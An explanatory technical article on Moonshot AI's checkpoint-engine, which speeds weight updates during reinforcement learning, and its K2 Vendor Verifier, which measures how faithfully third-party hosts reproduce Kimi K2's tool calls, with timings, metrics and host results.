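# Moonshot AI's checkpoint-engine and K2 Vendor Verifier

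## Kimi K2 in July 2025: open weights, hosts and tool calls

Checkpoint-engine and K2 Vendor Verifier are two open-source tools that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released in September 2025 for running its language model Kimi K2. Checkpoint-engine copies new weights into running servers while a model is in training. K2 Vendor Verifier tests whether Kimi K2 produces the same tool calls when other companies run it as when Moonshot does. A tool call is a structured message from a model that names a function for the calling program to run, such as a web search, and gives its arguments. The need for both tools arose from Kimi K2's size and Moonshot's decision to let anyone download it.

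Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K2 through its own paid service, the official API, on 11 July 2025, according to its *New Feature Release Log* (2025). The company also published the model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to shape the model's behavior. K2 is therefore an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run. The Mooncake team, which builds software for serving large models, described K2's design in LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The model has about 1 trillion parameters, many of them in 384 blocks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router picks a few experts, so the model uses only about 32 billion parameters. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must be available.

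Moonshot built K2 for tasks in which a model takes many steps with tools. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, K2 scored 76.5 percent, second to GPT-4.1 at 80.1 percent in the comparison DeepLearning.AI published in *Born To Be Agentic*. K2 has a permissive licence, the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The paragraph requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". Other companies may otherwise run the model and charge for it.

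### Why most users rely on a host

Few people who use K2 run it themselves. Moonshot's deployment guide, cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), gives the smallest workable installation as 16 Nvidia H200 or H20 GPUs for the FP8 weights at a context length of 128K tokens. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, so a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a typical server would hold the weights but leave very little working memory for conversations, which probably explains why the minimum is 16.

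The hardware requirement has since fallen for one model and risen for another. K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, came with 4-bit weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* puts its minimum at 8 H200s. For the much larger Kimi K3 of 2026, NVIDIA lists 32 H200s as a prerequisite in one of its recipes. Willison expected that K2.5, the January 2026 model, would run on a pair of $10,000 Mac Studios, as earlier K2 models had, which might be enough for one person's experiments but hardly for a product with many users.

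So most developers send their requests to a host, a company that runs another company's open-weight model and sells access to it. Groq, an American firm that designs its own chips, was among the first to offer K2. The developer pays by the token and can't inspect the machine that runs the model. The output is labelled "Kimi K2", but it depends on a good deal of surrounding software as well as the weights.

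### One request from start to finish

Moonshot AI's developer guide, *Tool Calling*, uses a function named `get_weather` that takes a city. Suppose it also takes a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and a user asks a chatbot about the weather in Beijing.

The chatbot's program sends the host the list of messages so far, which here contains only the question, and a description of the tool. The description includes the tool's name, a sentence on when to use it, and a schema, which formally states which arguments the tool accepts and their types. This schema has two required text fields, `city` and `unit`, and `unit` has only two permitted values. The program can also send sampling settings. Moonshot's example sets the temperature, which controls how far the output may stray from the most probable token, to 0.3. A host that ignores this setting or substitutes its own default runs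 K2 differently from how the caller asked.

K2 takes one continuous text as input, so the conversation and the tool description must first be combined. The chat template, a set of rules that Moonshot supplies with the weights, does this and adds special markers to show where each part begins. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, so that K2 generates a reply. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. If the host has an old copy of the template, or its software fills the template in incorrectly, K2 gets a prompt in a format it was not trained on. The output may still look like a normal answer, so the fault is easy to miss.

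The inference engine, the software that loads the weights and answers requests, then generates the response. The two common open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. The engine computes a probability for every possible next token, samples one, appends it and repeats. If all goes well, K2 generates a marker that opens a section of tool calls, another that opens a single call, the identifier `functions.get_weather:0`, a separating marker, the arguments `{"city": "Beijing", "unit": "celsius"}`, and the closing markers.

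A host can change the outcome at this stage in two ways. It can quantize the model, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. K2's weights come in 8 bits, and storing them in 4 halves the memory they need but slightly changes the token probabilities, and so sometimes the tokens chosen. The host can also leave out constrained decoding, in which the engine checks the schema at each step and blocks any token that would break it. With ordinary sampling, K2 can write "C" for the unit or omit the field. Moonshot AI's API documentation of July 2026 lists constrained decoding as on by default, under a parameter named `strict`. Valid arguments from the official API therefore depend on both the model and this filter, which a host does not get by downloading only the weights.

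The engine's output is still text. A parser must find the markers, extract the function name and arguments, and put them into the fields the caller's program expects. Moonshot's guide includes a minimal parser, a few lines of Python with two search patterns. If the opening marker is missing, this parser returns an empty list and the program treats the whole output as an ordinary reply. On SGLang, the operator has to turn on the K2 parser with a launch option, as the launch command in SGLang's *Kimi K2* shows. If parsing fails, no function runs, and the user may see raw markers in the chat window.

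The host then sends a response in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Runware, another host, includes a complete example in its K2.6 documentation, in which the model calls a tool that checks whether a service is healthy. The text field is empty, a separate field holds the call with its identifier and arguments, and `finish_reason`, which records why generation ended, is "tool_calls". The model generated 17 tokens for this response. The caller's program, not K2, runs the function, such as a weather lookup. It then appends the result to the messages under the same identifier and sends everything back. K2 may then ask for another tool or write the answer. If it writes the answer, `finish_reason` is "stop".

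The loop in Moonshot's sample code continues only while that field's value is "tool_calls". If a host returns "stop" on a response that contains a call, the program treats the task as finished and never fetches the weather. Moonshot warns in a code comment that the value can differ between engines and that developers may have to adjust the check.

The identifier can also cause errors. It should consist of the word "functions", the function's name, and a counter that starts at 0 and rises with every call in the conversation, but some versions of vLLM and SGLang generated random identifiers instead. When the history contained these, K2 could lose the format and put its markers into the ordinary text. Moonshot lists this failure first in its FAQ and describes it as a tool-call crash. It occurs only from the second round on, once the first call is part of the history, so a developer who tested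 a host with a single question would not have seen it.

Wu and colleagues, who work at a Tencent security lab, treat what a host sells as a bundle of five things: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the decoding and serving settings, and the API conventions, including the tool-call format. They argue that a customer can observe that the bundle behaves differently from a trusted copy, but cannot tell from text alone which part changed or whether the change was deliberate. An honest host with an outdated template can look the same as a dishonest one with a cheaper model, so a bad score on a test of hosts should not be taken as proof of cheating.

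### The first complaints

In July 2025, within days of K2's release, a developer opened a thread on Groq's community forum titled *Groq kimi k2 tool call issues*. K2 had run smoothly the night before through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, but by morning many tool calls were failing. The developer noticed that only the requests that ended with the `finish_reason` "tool_calls" worked.

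Groq's staff replied that they had told the Kimi team and were "adding a ton of optimizations right now". They later reported several fixes, said more were coming, and attributed part of the problem to how their API processed tool calls. They added that customers should not have to pay for failed calls. One reply described web searches that still ended in errors or produced a function call as plain text. Another put the remaining failure rate in the coding tool OpenCode at around 5 percent.

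This evidence is weak by itself. It comes from a few users of one host, the 5 percent figure is someone's impression, and the requests passed through OpenRouter, which could have added faults. But the weights probably weren't the cause, because the same model worked in the evening and failed in the morning while the host was changing its software, and the host's own staff attributed some of the problem to their side of the API.

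In a thread about K2-0905, the September update, titled *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a Groq staff member wrote that constrained decoding was in the works, perhaps a couple of months off. In the meantime, Groq had made its parser stricter about detecting faulty calls, so that customers would get an error message and could try again. In another thread, *I am facing JSON parsing issues with Kimi K2 0905*, staff explained that they could not force the model to call a tool, even when the customer's settings required one. Neither reply gives a failure rate, but they show that at least one large host was selling K2 for tool use without one of the safeguards that Moonshot's later documentation treats as the default.

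### Moonshot as publisher and seller

Moonshot has a commercial interest here because it gives the weights away and also sells access to the same models, by the token, in competition with every host. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card that accompanies those weights, also directs readers to the official API. More recently, Moonshot gave itself a short head start over other hosts with K3.1 Pro. It began selling access on 23 October 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and promised the weights for 4 November, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). The weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

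Moonshot has conflicting interests in how well other hosts run Kimi. A developer whose tool calls fail on a cheap host may well conclude that Kimi is a bad model, so Moonshot has reason to want its competitors to run it properly. It also works directly with some of them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offered K2.6 on the day of release in partnership with Moonshot (*Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI*, 2026). But a published table in which the official API comes first is good advertising for that API. When Moonshot began testing hosts that autumn, it was also competing with them. That does not make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to care whether outsiders can repeat them.

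### The later models

Moonshot has replaced K2 several times since, and has updated its testing along with the models. The date below for K2.7 Code is the publication date of Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026).

| Model | Release | Main change | Official API, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2 | 11 July 2025 | | Ended 25 May 2026 |
| K2-0905 | 5 September 2025 | Longer context | Ended 25 May 2026 |
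| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Reasons before it answers; 4-bit weights | Ended 25 May 2026 |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Accepts images | Ended 31 August 2026 |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Longer coding and agent tasks | Closed to new customers |
| K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | Coding variant | Closed to new customers |
| K3 | 16 July 2026, weights on 27 July | 2.8 trillion parameters | On sale |
| K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, weights in early November | Further training of K3 | On sale |

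Moonshot's own pages confirm reports that the K2 line is about to leave the official API. According to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, the company is closing the K2 series to newly registered users from 31 October 2026 and plans to retire all K2 models by the end of December. Most had already been retired, and the end dates in Moonshot AI's *Model List* leave only K2.6, K2.7 Code and the high-speed variant of K2.7 Code for December. The published weights will remain available, so hosts can keep selling K2. But Moonshot used its own service as the reference in its tests, and the official K2-0905 has been unavailable since May 2026. Anyone repeating the autumn 2025 tests has to use stored answers or set up a reference copy.

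### Why training needs weight copying

Inference engines also do part of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores for its attempts. In the first phase, the rollout, inference engines run the current model to generate a large batch of attempts, for example at fixing a bug, and a program scores each one. In the training step, separate software uses the scores to adjust the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. The inference engines still hold the old weights, so checkpoint-engine copies the new ones to them before the next rollout. Otherwise the model would keep learning from attempts by an outdated version of itself. A long training run may repeat this cycle thousands of times. With K2, each round means moving about a terabyte, even at 8 bits per parameter, to every group of GPUs that holds a copy of the model, and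 the GPUs sit idle while they wait. Checkpoint-engine reduces that wait to about 20 seconds.

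## September 2025: checkpoint-engine and fast weight updates

In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) describe a production training workload in which GPUs spent up to 27 percent of the total running time waiting for new weights. They say this happens because models built from many experts, like K2, have more weights to move for each token's worth of computation, and because GPU speeds are rising faster than the speeds of the networks between them.

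When Moonshot began reinforcement learning on K2, a single parameter update took up to 10 minutes, according to its *How Kimi K2 Achieves Efficient RL Parameter Updates*. After about two months of using a version that took 20 seconds, the company published the core of the software as checkpoint-engine.

### Separate systems on shared machines

Two arrangements of the GPUs are common. In colocated training, the training and inference engines take turns on the same GPUs, and the idle one frees its GPU memory for the other. In disaggregated training, each engine has its own GPUs. Colocated training still requires copying weights because the two engines split the model differently, so the part a GPU holds after a training step is usually not the part it needs for inference.

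Moonshot mostly uses colocated training, but it runs the training and inference engines in separate containers, which are isolated software environments on the same machine. This lets its training and inference developers work independently. The inference container also resembles the one behind the public Kimi service, so Moonshot can reuse its existing tools. But the two engines can't easily join one process group, a set of GPU processes that can exchange data through a communication library. Checkpoint-engine is a layer between them that transfers the weights from training to inference.

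Moonshot's researchers considered passing the weights through a network file system but rejected the idea because it would have needed a total bandwidth of several petabytes per second (Kimi Team, K2 technical report, 2025). They instead broadcast the full set of weights to every GPU and let the inference engine select the parts it needs. Most of the data each GPU receives is therefore discarded. In a 16-GPU installation of K2, each GPU keeps only about a sixteenth. However, this method works regardless of how the training and inference engines divide the model, so developers can change one engine without breaking the other.

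Moonshot has given two rather different assessments of this choice. In the technical report, the Kimi Team wrote that the full broadcast was faster than sending each GPU only its own part, because it needed less synchronization and used the network better. In the later engineering account, Moonshot conceded that a controller with knowledge of both layouts would be fastest in theory, but defended the broadcast as simpler and fast enough. Both assessments could be true if Moonshot's own attempt at selective transfer was slow, but the technical report gives no timings for it.

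### From 10 minutes to 20 seconds

Moonshot wrote the first version of checkpoint-engine for an earlier model, k1.5. Each training process had its own worker, which broadcast the weights one tensor (a block of numbers) at a time. For each tensor, the worker also created a memory handle and passed it to vLLM. The handle let vLLM, running on the same machine, read the tensor from GPU memory without copying it.

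This worked for k1.5 but not for K2 on a large cluster of H800s (Nvidia GPUs made for the Chinese market), where it took up to 10 minutes. K2 has so many tensors that the network had to carry many small messages, and vLLM spent a long time packing and unpacking handles. The broadcast and the loading also ran one after the other. Memory use varied between layers, and sometimes a GPU ran out.

The engineers first grouped the separate tensors into fixed-size buffers called buckets. Checkpoint-engine shares the buffers with vLLM once, at the start, and then sends only a short description of each bucket's contents. The engineers also used two buffers, so vLLM could load weights from one while the next broadcast filled the other. With these changes, an update took 2 minutes.

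That was still far from the network's limit. Before each broadcast, the workers had to wait for a single GPU to copy its part of the weights from the machine's main memory, at 40 to 50 GiB per second. At that speed, copying 1 TiB takes 20 to 26 seconds, not including broadcasting or loading. vLLM also did unnecessary work. It rebuilt its table of parameter names on every request and repeatedly made the CPU wait for the GPU when loading expert weights. The engineers fixed both problems by caching the lookups.

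Moonshot planned to copy the weights through a pipeline with three stages running at once. While one bucket of weights moved from main memory to the GPU, the workers would broadcast a second and vLLM would load a third. In theory, this hides most of the copying time. It failed on H800 and H20 machines because the copy from main memory and the broadcast both use PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the machine. The two competed for bandwidth and slowed each other down, so the stages ran more or less in sequence.

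Moonshot solved this by giving up some of the overlap. All the GPUs first copy their own shares from main memory at the same time, using every PCIe connection. The broadcast and the loading then run in parallel. When it is a GPU's turn to send, it moves data from one part of its own memory to another, which takes almost no time. The first step gets faster as the cluster grows. On 256 GPUs, each share of a 1 TiB model is 4 GiB, which takes about a tenth of a second to copy at 40 GiB per second. With this change and the cached lookups, Moonshot's updates took about 20 seconds.

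### Running an update

The main component of the published code is `ParameterServer`, which a developer operates with three commands. The first, `register_checkpoint`, gives it a named set of weights, either as files on disk or as tensors from the training engine. Each worker holds part of the weights in main memory. A developer can register several sets under different names and switch between them, for example to compare two versions of a model.

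With `gather_metas`, the workers exchange descriptions of the tensors they hold. Checkpoint-engine uses these to plan the transfer and choose a bucket size. The last command, `update`, moves the weights. The developer supplies a function that contacts the inference engine, and checkpoint-engine then uses a message queue to direct the loading, one bucket at a time. If there is too little GPU memory to overlap the stages, checkpoint-engine runs them one after another.

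Checkpoint-engine can update weights in two ways. Broadcast, the default, updates all the inference engines together and suits the normal training cycle. P2P (peer to peer) is for engines that join late or restart while the others are busy. These engines fetch the weights from the main memory of machines that already have them, using RDMA, which reads another machine's memory over the network without involving its processor. The transfer takes no GPU memory from the busy engines.

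Moonshot published timings for both methods in the README of an early release (*Checkpoint Engine*) and new timings with version 0.4.0 (*Checkpoint Engine*, 2026). All times are in seconds.

| Model and GPUs | Broadcast, 2025 | P2P, 2025 | Broadcast, v0.4.0 | P2P, v0.4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 8 H800 | 3.94 | 8.83 | 3.47 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-235B, 8 H800 | 6.75 | 16.47 | 6.22 | 7.10 |
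| DeepSeek-V3.1, 16 H20 | 12.22 | 25.77 | 10.19 | 11.80 |
| Kimi K2, 16 H20 | 15.45 | 36.24 | 14.36 | 17.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 256 H20 | 13.88 | 33.30 | 11.33 | 11.81 |
| Kimi K2, 256 H20 | 21.50 | 34.49 | 16.04 | 16.75 |

Moonshot estimates that the connections between its machines carry at least 100 GiB per second. At that rate, 1 TiB (1,024 GiB) takes about 10 seconds. The K2 update on 256 GPUs took 21.50 seconds, or about 48 GiB per second, roughly half the available bandwidth. Version 0.4.0 reaches about 64 GiB per second. Some of that gain may come from using more memory rather than from better code, because Moonshot also raised the bucket size in this test from 2.99 to 8 GiB, which it says affects the time.

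Even in the 256-GPU tests, the P2P times are for updating at most 16 GPUs, the equivalent of one restarted engine. P2P was slow at first because one GPU in the new engine fetched each bucket and then passed it to the others, with no overlap between the two steps. Version 0.4.0 assigns buckets to pairs of senders and receivers to use more of the network, which halved the time for K2.

In both versions of the README, Moonshot claims that updating K2 takes about 20 seconds "across thousands of GPUs", but neither table goes beyond 256. The claim is plausible, because going from 16 GPUs to 256 added only 6 seconds to a K2 broadcast in the first table and less than 2 in the second. A few thousand GPUs might not add much more, but this is extrapolation, and Moonshot doesn't give the size of the H800 cluster where it measured the 20 seconds.

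### Failed engines and faster starts

Moonshot developed P2P updates to deal with crashes. On a large cluster an inference engine occasionally fails, and at Moonshot one failure could bring down the whole training run. Restarting the engine was slow because the current weights had gone directly from training to inference and were not on disk in a form that vLLM could load. A normal broadcast was impractical because the healthy engines would have had to take part, and they didn't have enough free GPU memory.

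Moonshot worked with the Mooncake team to add Mooncake's transfer software, which let a failed engine get its weights back in about 40 seconds while the others kept running. The open-source release includes the transfer method, but Moonshot kept in-house a second layer of software that detects failures, restarts vLLM and converts checkpoints.

The same transfer also speeds up ordinary launches. An inference engine normally reads its weights from disk, then compiles and prepares its GPU code. Moonshot instead starts vLLM with placeholder weights, so this preparation can begin immediately while checkpoint-engine reads the real weights. When vLLM is ready, one update replaces the placeholders. Moonshot says a considerable portion of its internal inference services start this way. In preliminary tests with DeepSeek-R1 on two machines, SGLang's developers found that this saved 20 seconds.

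Much faster methods now exist for restarts. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background program that keeps the weights in GPU memory when an engine stops, so the next engine can connect to them. This cut the loading time for a trillion-parameter model from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. The method restores weights that the machine already has, so it complements weight updates during training but can't replace them.

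### Limits at release and later adoption

At release, Moonshot had tested checkpoint-engine only with vLLM. vLLM could not correctly update FP8 weights like K2's while running, so users had to apply a patch. Moonshot had tested the patch only on K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Version 0.4.0, released on 2 February 2026, still needs the patch. It also still lacks the three-stage pipeline, which Moonshot notes could be useful on hardware where the copying and the broadcast don't compete for PCIe.

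A second inference engine, SGLang, now supports checkpoint-engine, and its documentation includes a guide. An SGLang server can start without weights and wait until checkpoint-engine delivers them.

Moonshot also proposed its update method to the vLLM project, which merged a version into its official examples. By 2026 many training frameworks had written add-ons for vLLM like checkpoint-engine's. Hao, Hegde and colleagues argue in *Native RL APIs in vLLM* that these add-ons duplicated work and tied each framework to particular versions of vLLM. In May 2026 they introduced a standard interface with four phases: set up the connection, start the update, transfer the weights and finish. It includes one transfer method for separate GPUs and another for shared ones, and developers can add their own. The last phase handles quantization processing, for which checkpoint-engine needed a patch. A new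 framework that uses vLLM therefore has less reason to adopt checkpoint-engine than one did in September 2025.

It is unclear whether Moonshot still used checkpoint-engine for Kimi K3. In *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* (2026), the vLLM team lists several years of joint work with Moonshot, including tool-call accuracy and caching, but does not mention checkpoint-engine. Outside developers don't need it for K3, because LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced support in Miles, an open-source training framework with its own methods for moving weights.

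### Faster ways to move the same weights

Within weeks of checkpoint-engine's release, the AI search company Perplexity showed how much time a full broadcast wastes. Its system, described in *fabric-lib* (2025), moved the weights of models up to K2's size from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. The system maps once, at the start, which training GPU holds each piece of the weights and which inference GPU needs it. After every training step, each training GPU writes its pieces directly into the memory of the inference GPUs that need them. The transfer uses every network card in the cluster, and no GPU receives the whole model.

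Several other groups have since timed the transfer of K2's weights:

| Method | Published | Time for K2 | GPUs | Format sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *fabric-lib* | October 2025 | 1.3 s | 256 training, 128 inference | 16-bit, converted to FP8 |
| checkpoint-engine 0.4.0 | February 2026 | 16.04 s | 256 H20 | FP8 |
| Miles P2P | April 2026 | 7.2 s | 256 training, 256 inference, H100 | FP8 |
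| vLLM with Ray Direct Transport | August 2026 | 7.53 s | 384 H100 | 16-bit |
| *WeightBridge* | September 2026 | about 3 s | 512 H100 | 16-bit |

The Miles figure comes from LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) and the one below it from vLLM's *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable because the clusters differ in size and hardware, and 16-bit weights take up twice as much space as FP8. LMSYS and Jiang and colleagues also compared their methods with Miles's existing ones, not with checkpoint-engine. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 16 seconds is hard to attribute to hardware alone, and it is evidence against the Kimi Team's claim that broadcasting everything is faster than selective transfer.

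The claim has more support when there are many copies of the inference engine. Jiang and colleagues found that the time Miles's selective method took grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, because each copy fetched its weights independently and the same senders became overloaded. Broadcast time stayed fairly stable, since the receivers pass data on to one another. LMSYS's selective method also needs an extra 32 GB of main memory for every training process, and on one 30-billion-parameter model it was slower than a broadcast, at 4.2 seconds against 2.5.

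Faster methods also tended to require the close coupling that Moonshot wanted to avoid. LMSYS rated Perplexity's approach "Very Complex" and was unsure whether it worked with more than one way of dividing the training model. WeightBridge largely avoids this trade-off. It gives every number in the model's files a unique label and runs each engine's normal loading function on the labels. The labels' final locations show which weights each GPU holds, so WeightBridge needs no prior knowledge of either engine. It then plans a transfer in which the trainers send only one copy of the model in total and the receiving machines share the pieces among themselves.

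Jiang and colleagues compare the result with a theoretical minimum:

*T*<sub>min</sub> = max(*M* / *B*<sub>T</sub>, *M*<sub>v</sub> / *B*<sub>v</sub>)

Here *M* is the size of the model and *B*<sub>T</sub> is the combined sending bandwidth of the trainers. *M*<sub>v</sub> is the amount of data one inference machine needs and *B*<sub>v</sub> is its receiving bandwidth, and the slowest machine sets the limit. In the K2 test, each inference machine needed about a quarter of a 2.05 TB model and could receive 400 GB per second, which gives a minimum of about 1.3 seconds. WeightBridge took 2.12 times that, or the roughly 3 seconds shown in the table. It can't yet convert between number formats during the transfer, so the test used 16-bit weights on both the trainers and the inference machines, although K2 usually uses FP8 for inference.

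The difference matters more when training steps are shorter. The Kimi Team called an update of under 30 seconds negligible for a typical step, and cutting an update from 16 seconds to 3 saves about 2 percent of a 10-minute step. But steps are getting shorter. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes training in which a step took less than five minutes and the weight transfer added 60 to 90 seconds, before the company rebuilt the transfer process.

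## Autumn 2025: what K2 Vendor Verifier measured and why hosts failed

Moonshot released K2 Vendor Verifier, or K2VV, in late September 2025, after two months of complaints about tool calls on other companies' servers. The company wrote in the project's README that users often choose a host for speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy. So it began sending the same requests to every host and publishing the results.

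*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a host runs a model correctly, cites early results in which some hosts had only 61 to 72 percent similarity to Moonshot's own service. But the first similarity score was crude. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of an early version of the project, describes it as a Euclidean distance between two sets of totals, such as how many responses ended in a tool call and how many calls were valid. On this measure, Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service scored 99.26 percent, Groq 89.39, Nebius 70.49 and AtlasCloud 48.93.

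vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a blog post about running K2 on that engine, gives the totals for Moonshot's two services, and these reproduce the Turbo score. The five totals differ by 20, 15, 5, 0 and 15, a Euclidean distance of 29.6. That is 0.74 percent of the 4,000 requests, which leaves a score of 99.26 percent. Totals can match even when individual answers don't, so a host could call a tool on entirely the wrong requests and still score 100 percent if it made the right number of calls. Moonshot later switched to comparing the answers request by request.

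### What the two scores count

Each of the 4,000 requests contains a conversation and a list of tools. Moonshot published half of them with the official API's answers. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for the EvalScope evaluation framework's version of the test, gives the length of the published K2 Thinking prompts as 155 to 36,436 characters, with a mean of about 4,300. In one sample, a meandering chat about downloading images, K2 could search the web or fetch a page. The official API did neither, so K2VV counts a tool call by a host as a disagreement.

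Trigger similarity measures whether a host calls tools on the same requests as the official API. K2VV decides this from `finish_reason` alone. If *O* is the number of requests on which the official API called a tool, *H* the number on which the host did, and *S* the number on which both did, then:

precision = *S* / *H*

recall = *S* / *O*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*S* / (*H* + *O*)

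Extra calls lower precision and missed calls lower recall. F1, the trigger similarity score, is high only when both are high. Requests where neither service called a tool don't affect the score.

On K2-0905, the official API called a tool 1,274 times, and vLLM called one 1,325 times after an engineer fixed its handling of K2. Based on the published precision of 81.96 percent and recall of 85.24 percent, both called a tool on about 1,086 of the same requests. vLLM therefore made about 239 calls that the official API did not make and missed about 188 that it did. Its F1 is 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274), or 83.57 percent.

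Schema accuracy is the share of a host's calls whose arguments satisfy the schema. vLLM made 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 (76.00 percent).

Neither score compares the contents of the calls. If the official API requests the weather in Beijing and a host requests it for Shanghai, K2VV still records the host's call as valid and in agreement with the official API. EvalScope keeps the official calls in its dataset so that later metrics can make that comparison.

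### Why the pass mark is only 80 percent

Repeated runs of the official API don't fully match each other either. Moonshot AI ran its own service several times and got an average F1 of 84 percent on K2-0905, with a low of 82.71. On K2 Thinking, the average was 76 percent and the low was 75.81. Moonshot AI set the pass marks a little below those lows, at 80 percent for K2-0905 and 73 percent for K2 Thinking.

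The disagreement comes from random sampling. In some conversations K2 almost always calls a tool, and in others it could go either way. Suppose it calls a tool on request *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. Two independent runs will each make about Σ*p*<sub>i</sub> calls and share about Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>² of them, so

F1 ≈ Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>² / Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>

K2 would score 84 percent against itself if, for example, it always called a tool on 870 requests, called one half the time on 810 others, and never called one on the rest. Moonshot tested K2 Thinking at a temperature of 1.0 and K2-0905 at 0.6. The higher temperature makes sampling more random, which probably explains some of K2 Thinking's lower agreement.

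A score above 84 percent isn't necessarily better. In the same example, a host that always called a tool on the 810 borderline requests would score 86 percent but match the official API less faithfully. The repaired vLLM's 83.57 percent is within the range of the official API's own runs, so by this measure vLLM triggered tool calls much as Moonshot's service did.

### The results of 15 November 2025

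Moonshot published exact trigger scores only for hosts below the pass mark. The table shows a selection of its K2-0905 results and adds vLLM's exact score from the blog post. The vLLM and SGLang rows are for the open-source engines themselves.

| Service or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official API | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
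| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | 83.57% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% | 80% or more |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 901 | 72.49% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Only Groq and Nebius missed the pass mark. Together and Baseten passed, but more than a quarter of their calls had invalid arguments. Moonshot set no pass mark for schema accuracy, though invalid arguments matter more to many users. If each call had an independent 72 percent chance of being valid, an agent would get through ten calls without an error about 4 percent of the time.

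Nebius failed mainly because it rarely called tools. Its F1 score implies about 485 calls in common with the official API, so it missed more than 60 percent of the official calls. Groq missed about 37 percent, but every call it returned was valid.

K2 Thinking's results were less spread out. Fireworks again had 100 percent schema accuracy, followed by SGLang at 95.52, vLLM at 87.22 and Together at 84.63. Two hosts missed the 73 percent threshold for trigger F1, NovitaAI narrowly at 72.22 and Chutes at 68.10. Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice the official API's 1,958. A host that called a tool on every request would have scored 66 percent, so F1 on this model barely distinguishes a moderate fault from a total failure to decide when to call a tool.

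A host's scores could also differ a lot between models. NovitaAI passed the K2-0905 test with 100 percent schema accuracy. DeepInfra scored 100 percent schema accuracy on K2-0905 but 86.91 percent on K2 Thinking, on the same test date. Neither table should be read as a general ranking of companies.

### How vLLM went from 218 valid calls to 1,007

The vLLM post shows how badly K2 can perform even with the right weights. It describes a test of K2-0905 on vLLM 0.11.0 using the files Moonshot had published. Out of 4,000 requests, 3,705 ended in "stop" and only 248 in a tool call. Of those calls, 218 were valid, compared with 1,286 valid calls in the reference run on the official API.

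To find the fault, the engineer built the prompts outside vLLM and sent them to a lower-level interface that doesn't apply the chat template. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant that vLLM was applying the template incorrectly. The template function takes a setting called `add_generation_prompt`, which adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's code accepted this setting only through a catch-all for extra settings. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings that a function names explicitly, so it dropped this one without an error message. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and K2 continued the text instead of replying. Moonshot fixed this by naming the setting in its published files, and the engineer also proposed a change to vLLM.

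A subtler fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. vLLM converted the empty text field that accompanies such a call into a list containing one empty text item. The template expected a string, so it printed the literal list into the prompt just before the tool call. Moonshot changed the template to handle both formats.

The last fault was in the parser, which expected an identifier like `functions.search:2` and split it at the period to get the function's name. Sometimes K2 wrote `search:2` instead, usually because the conversation contained identifiers in that style from another system. Without a period, the parser failed and discarded the whole call, even if its arguments were correct. The first two repairs made these irregular identifiers less common, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.

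After the repairs, which did not change the weights, vLLM made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Those figures come from the post's final table and match Moonshot's. The post's text gives 971 valid calls, perhaps from a different run.

Schema accuracy fell during the same repairs, from 88 percent (218 of 248) to 76 percent, even though the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. The broken prompts had suppressed most calls, and most of the rest were valid. Anyone who compared only schema accuracy would have preferred the broken server. Nebius had a milder version of this pattern, with few calls and fairly high schema accuracy, but that alone doesn't establish that it had the same fault.

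The unrepaired vLLM server would have scored about 55 percent on Moonshot's original similarity measure. AtlasCloud and Chutes initially scored about 49 percent on it, and by 15 November both were above the 80 percent trigger mark for K2-0905. A fault in the prompts or the parser could explain their low early scores even if the weights were unchanged.

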